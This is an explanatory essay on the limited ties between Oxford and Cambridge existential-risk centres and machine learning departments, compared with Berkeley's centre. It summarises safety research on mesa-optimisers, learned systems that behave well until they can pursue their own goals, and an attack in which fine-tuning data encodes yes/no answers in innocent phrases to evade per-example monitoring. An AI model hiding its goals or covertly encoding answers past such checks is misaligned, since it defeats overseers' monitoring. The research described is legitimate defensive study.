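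### Did machine learning researchers take the subject seriously?

Sandberg recalls that some of FHI's topics "once elicited sneers of derision", but he does not name the sceptical AI practitioners or say where they worked. The most direct report of low regard within Oxford concerns the philosophers. An academic from another department told Ough that they "didn't have much regard" for FHI.

The machine learning academics named in the history of the centres are mostly people who took part in their work. Osborne and Weller helped organise the 2015 symposium, Gal co-wrote the lava study, and Wooldridge and Abate worked on games between agents. They are a biased sample, because a professor who thought the subject foolish had no reason to attend workshops or write papers about it, and probably ignored it.

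One doubt about research on the risks of advanced AI was that nobody could study the behaviour of machines that did not exist. FHI responded by proving theorems about idealised agents and running experiments on simple ones, as in the work on off switches and Atari games. This work showed that the problems were precise enough to study, but not that they would arise in real systems.

Another objection was that advanced AI was too distant to matter. Sandberg acknowledges that in FHI's early days most mainstream thinkers did not expect fast progress. FHI responded partly by surveying AI researchers. In a 2017 survey led by Katja Grace, they expected human-level AI within a few decades and gave a non-trivial probability to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. A later survey by Baobao Zhang and others found machine learning researchers less concerned than the public about value alignment.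 These findings are compatible, because a researcher may think a disaster possible and still consider it someone else's problem.

Views also differed on what advanced AI would look like. Seth Baum, who runs a think tank on catastrophic risk, told Ough that AI seemed to be developing as many systems rather than as one that breaks out and takes over the world. Eric Drexler had made a related argument at FHI in 2019, saying that many tasks did not require an agent with goals and that companies would find it more natural to build collections of specialised services. Baum added that it would be harsh to call the single-system view a mistake, because meaningful AI did not yet exist when Bostrom proposed it. Companies have since built both chatbots with little independence and agents that act for long periods, so neither view was entirely wrong.

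General scepticism probably discouraged some people, particularly before 2015. However, the evidence that it kept Oxford's or Cambridge's machine learning groups away from the centres is weak, and by 2019 several of the groups' senior members were already working on the subject.

### What academics got credit for

Even researchers who wanted to work together had to publish something that counted in their own field. The pseudonymous analyst who wrote the yearly reviews complained about this in 2021, citing a paper on imitation by Michael Cohen and colleagues as the example.

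Their paper describes an AI system that learns by copying a teacher. It keeps a set of plausible models of the teacher, each of which predicts how likely the teacher is to take each action. The system takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks the teacher what to do.

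For instance, suppose there are two plausible models of a driving instructor at a junction:

| | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% |
| Model B | 40% | 60% |
| Lowest | 40% | 30% |

In an example with invented numbers, the system turns left 40% of the time, turns right 30% of the time and asks the instructor the other 30%. It asks less often as it watches the instructor and rules out bad models.

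The safety benefit comes from using the lowest probability that any plausible model gives to an action. Suppose one model has predicted the instructor perfectly so far but now predicts that the instructor will drive into a wall. If an accurate model gives that action a probability of zero, the lowest value is zero and the system will not drive into the wall. As long as an accurate model is among the plausible ones, the system never takes an action more often than the instructor would.

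In a post on an AI safety forum, the researchers explained that the method was meant to deal with "mesa-optimisers", learned systems that have their own goals and may behave well until they have a chance to pursue them. The paper does not contain the word "mesa". The analyst suspected that peer reviewers were the reason, though nobody has confirmed this, and thought the omission made the paper's importance much harder to see. A computer scientist in Oxford who read only the paper could easily have missed its connection with FHI's worries.

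FHI and the departments also valued different kinds of work. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". At a 2019 meeting where FHI's members listed things that might destroy the institute, ten voted for the suggestion that too much of its research stayed in private documents and so had little influence. Keeping research private may suit a philosopher with a secure income, but doctoral students in machine learning need conference papers.

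When FHI was short of money, its staff felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise, and they produced 40 journal articles between November 2005 and July 2007. Few of these would have helped a computer scientist's career. Sandberg also says that FHI did some of its research mainly to meet grant requirements.

Incentives are a weaker explanation than they first appear, because FHI and DeepMind researchers still wrote papers together despite facing review at the same conferences. Reviewers may have influenced how Cohen and colleagues described their work, but they did not prevent it. DeepMind's researchers may have been freer to take risks than a doctoral student or a lecturer without a permanent post.

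### Dependence on a few people

The collaborations depended heavily on four people. At least 12 of the 17 joint technical papers counted under the loose rule had Evans, Cohen, Carey or Krueger as an author. Evans, Cohen and Carey were connected with FHI, and Krueger left Cambridge in 2024.

FHI's employment policy made such dependence more likely. It gave people contracts of two or three years because dismissing anyone within the university was very difficult. Sandberg estimated that it offered an extension to only about 30% of them. This let it take a chance on unusual candidates, but a collaboration between two groups may take a year to produce anything, and a doctorate lasts longer than many of the contracts did. A professor had little reason to plan a long project around someone who would probably leave before it ended.

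Some of the people who left joined companies. Jan Leike later led alignment work at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic, according to Ough. Allan Dafoe, who had founded FHI's governance team, joined DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to develop safe AI. Companies could pay more than Oxford's salary scales allowed and had far more computing power.

However, departures alone do not destroy a research group. University groups always lose their doctoral students. Rohin Shah left Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI for DeepMind as soon as he graduated, but his professor was still there to recruit the next students. When Carey or Evans left FHI, no senior computer scientist remained to recruit successors.

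### The centre at Berkeley

Stuart Russell, a computer science professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. The table compares it with FHI and CSER, using the 2020 and 2021 yearly reviews and the same definition of technical output as before.

| | Berkeley centre | FHI | CSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' fields | Computer science | Philosophy | Astronomy, philosophy and software |
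| Spending | $1.65 million in 2020, $1.25 million in 2021 | Undisclosed | £854,000 in 2019–20 |
| Items described | 22 | 30 | 15 |
| Technical items | 15 (68%) | 8 (27%) | 1 (7%) |

Two of Berkeley's 15 technical items are borderline: a competition for agents in the game Minecraft, and a model of how people judge others' preferences from the time they take to answer. Even without them, Berkeley has more than FHI and CSER together. The real difference is larger, because the analyst described only a sample of Berkeley's papers and noted that Berkeley produced far more than the other organisations.

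Money does not seem to explain the gap. CSER's £854,000 was worth about $1.1 million, not much less than Berkeley spent in 2021, and FHI had received a grant of £13.3 million. Berkeley's budget may leave out some costs, such as professors' salaries and support for students with other funding, but having those costs covered elsewhere is an advantage of being inside a computer science department.

The kind of work differed as well. Several Berkeley projects were ordinary ones for computer science students that also bore on safety. In one paper, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied an agent whose objective leaves out some things people care about. With limited resources, the agent sacrifices whatever its objective omits. If a household robot gets credit for clean floors but not for quiet, it may run the vacuum cleaner all night. Other Berkeley researchers looked inside neural networks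 for groups of neurons with separate functions, or trained agents first without human feedback so that they would need less of it later.

Russell's centre had other advantages. It concentrated on AI, whereas FHI and CSER also studied pandemics and other threats. It opened after *Superintelligence* had made the subject better known, and it was close to OpenAI in San Francisco. It could also raise money freely, and had about $11 million in cash and pledges at the end of 2021, when FHI could not ask for donations. So the comparison cannot isolate the effect of having a computer scientist as founder.

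CFI provides a partial check, since it also had a leading machine learning researcher, Ghahramani. But he was deputy to a philosopher and his large research group was based elsewhere in the university, whereas Russell ran his own centre. A centre probably gains little from a famous professor's affiliation unless the professor's students also do their research there.

Being closer to mainstream computer science had a drawback. The analyst thought that some of the Berkeley centre's work was only loosely related to existential risk, and found that the safety chapter in the 2020 edition of Russell's textbook dealt mainly with current problems such as discrimination. FHI's distance from computer science may have made it easier to ask about dangers that did not yet exist.

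### Oxford after FHI

By 2024, AI safety had much more money and public attention, and Britain had a government institute for it. If the subject's reputation caused the earlier shortage of ties, they should then have multiplied, with or without the old centres. Ties did multiply in Oxford, though with different partners.

Yarin Gal became a research director at the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, where he founded a team on safeguards, and now advises the AI Security Institute, according to OATML. His group's recent publications include much technical safety work. One paper tested a way to protect models that anyone can download. Developers usually try to train dangerous knowledge out of such a model, but an attacker can often undo this with a few dozen more training steps. The researchers instead removed text on certain dangerous subjects before training began, then trained several models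 with 6.9 billion parameters each. These models were substantially resistant to attempts to restore the missing knowledge.

Another of Gal's papers concerns companies that let customers train a model further over the internet. A company may check each training example and each answer separately to catch misuse. The researchers showed that a malicious customer can evade these checks with training examples that all look harmless. The model might learn to begin an answer with one polite phrase to mean "yes" and another to mean "no", so that every answer looks innocent but the customer can decode it. The researchers used this attack to obtain answers to harmful multiple-choice questions through OpenAI's own service.

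The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Welcome to the AIGI Year-End Newsletter* (2024) describes closer links between governance researchers and technical departments. The Initiative was advising students in engineering and computer science, and expected to fund seven doctorates a year from autumn 2025. In 2019, FHI had offered to fund up to eight, but in almost any subject. The Initiative's first social evening for people interested in technical governance drew nearly 100 researchers, and it had held more than 20 three-hour sessions for researchers and doctoral students to work in the same room. A newsletter presents its own organisation's year favourably, and the seven doctorates were still a plan, but none of this depended on a philosophy faculty, because the Initiative belongs to the Oxford Martin School.

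One paper involved many of the separate groups. Gal, Robert Trager of the Initiative, Krueger, Hernández-Orallo, Sören Mindermann and 14 others wrote about the limits of "unlearning", which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. They pointed out that a model might combine several harmless facts into something dangerous, so removing the obviously dangerous facts may not be enough. Removing the harmless ones too would damage the model's legitimate uses. The paper could count as joint work because Hernández-Orallo has a tie to CFI and Gal's group is in Oxford. However, it is mainly a survey of unsolved problems, so it is not technical output as defined earlier.

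### Cambridge in 2026

Both Cambridge centres have survived, under directors who took over from the founding generation. In 2021, CSER expected all its existing grants to end by mid-2024, so it must have found other funding since. CFI's ten-year founding grant was awarded in December 2015, so it has either ended or is about to. CFI's future therefore depends on funders who may not share the Leverhulme Trust's original plan for a partnership between four universities.

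In Cambridge, links between the centres and the engineering department do not appear to have increased as they have in Oxford. Weller, Krueger and Ghahramani once connected the department with the centres, but only Weller still does. The clearest recent collaboration is the paper on general scales for testing language models, and the leading computer scientists on it came from Valencia.

Both universities had access to the same government institute and many of the same donors, and both worked amid the same public concern, so something local must explain why Oxford gained more. Gal and Osborne were already established at Oxford and could connect new students with new institutions. Cambridge lost Krueger, the engineering professor most committed to existential safety, just as money for the subject was increasing. However, two cities are a very small sample, and Cambridge's newer projects may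 take a few years to be published.

### Which explanation fits the timing?

The table puts the explanation that best fits the dates first.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A few people | Ties rise and fall with particular researchers | Joint papers peaked in 2020 and 2021, mainly through Cohen and Carey, then declined |
| Administration | Few shared senior posts at any time, and a fall after the freeze | Both happened in Oxford, but Cambridge also had few ties |
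| Purpose | Little technical work throughout | True of CSER, but FHI began hiring technical researchers in 2011 |
| Scepticism | More ties as the subject becomes respectable | Departments did more safety research, but less of it with the old centres |
| Incentives | More ties as leading conferences accept safety papers | Accepted papers rose steeply after 2022, while joint papers did not |

Dependence on a few people is the explanation that best fits the evidence, but it doesn't explain why so few people were involved. In Oxford, a convincing reason is that senior computer scientists were difficult to appoint. Shared doctorates avoided this difficulty, and the peak in collaboration in 2020 and 2021 came largely from them, as one would expect if appointments had been the main obstacle. For CSER, the choice of research subjects is a better explanation than any hiring rule.

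The low ranking of scepticism and incentives as explanations is less certain, because both obstacles eased just as FHI was shrinking. If FHI had still been able to hire in 2023, it might have found plenty of willing partners in Oxford.
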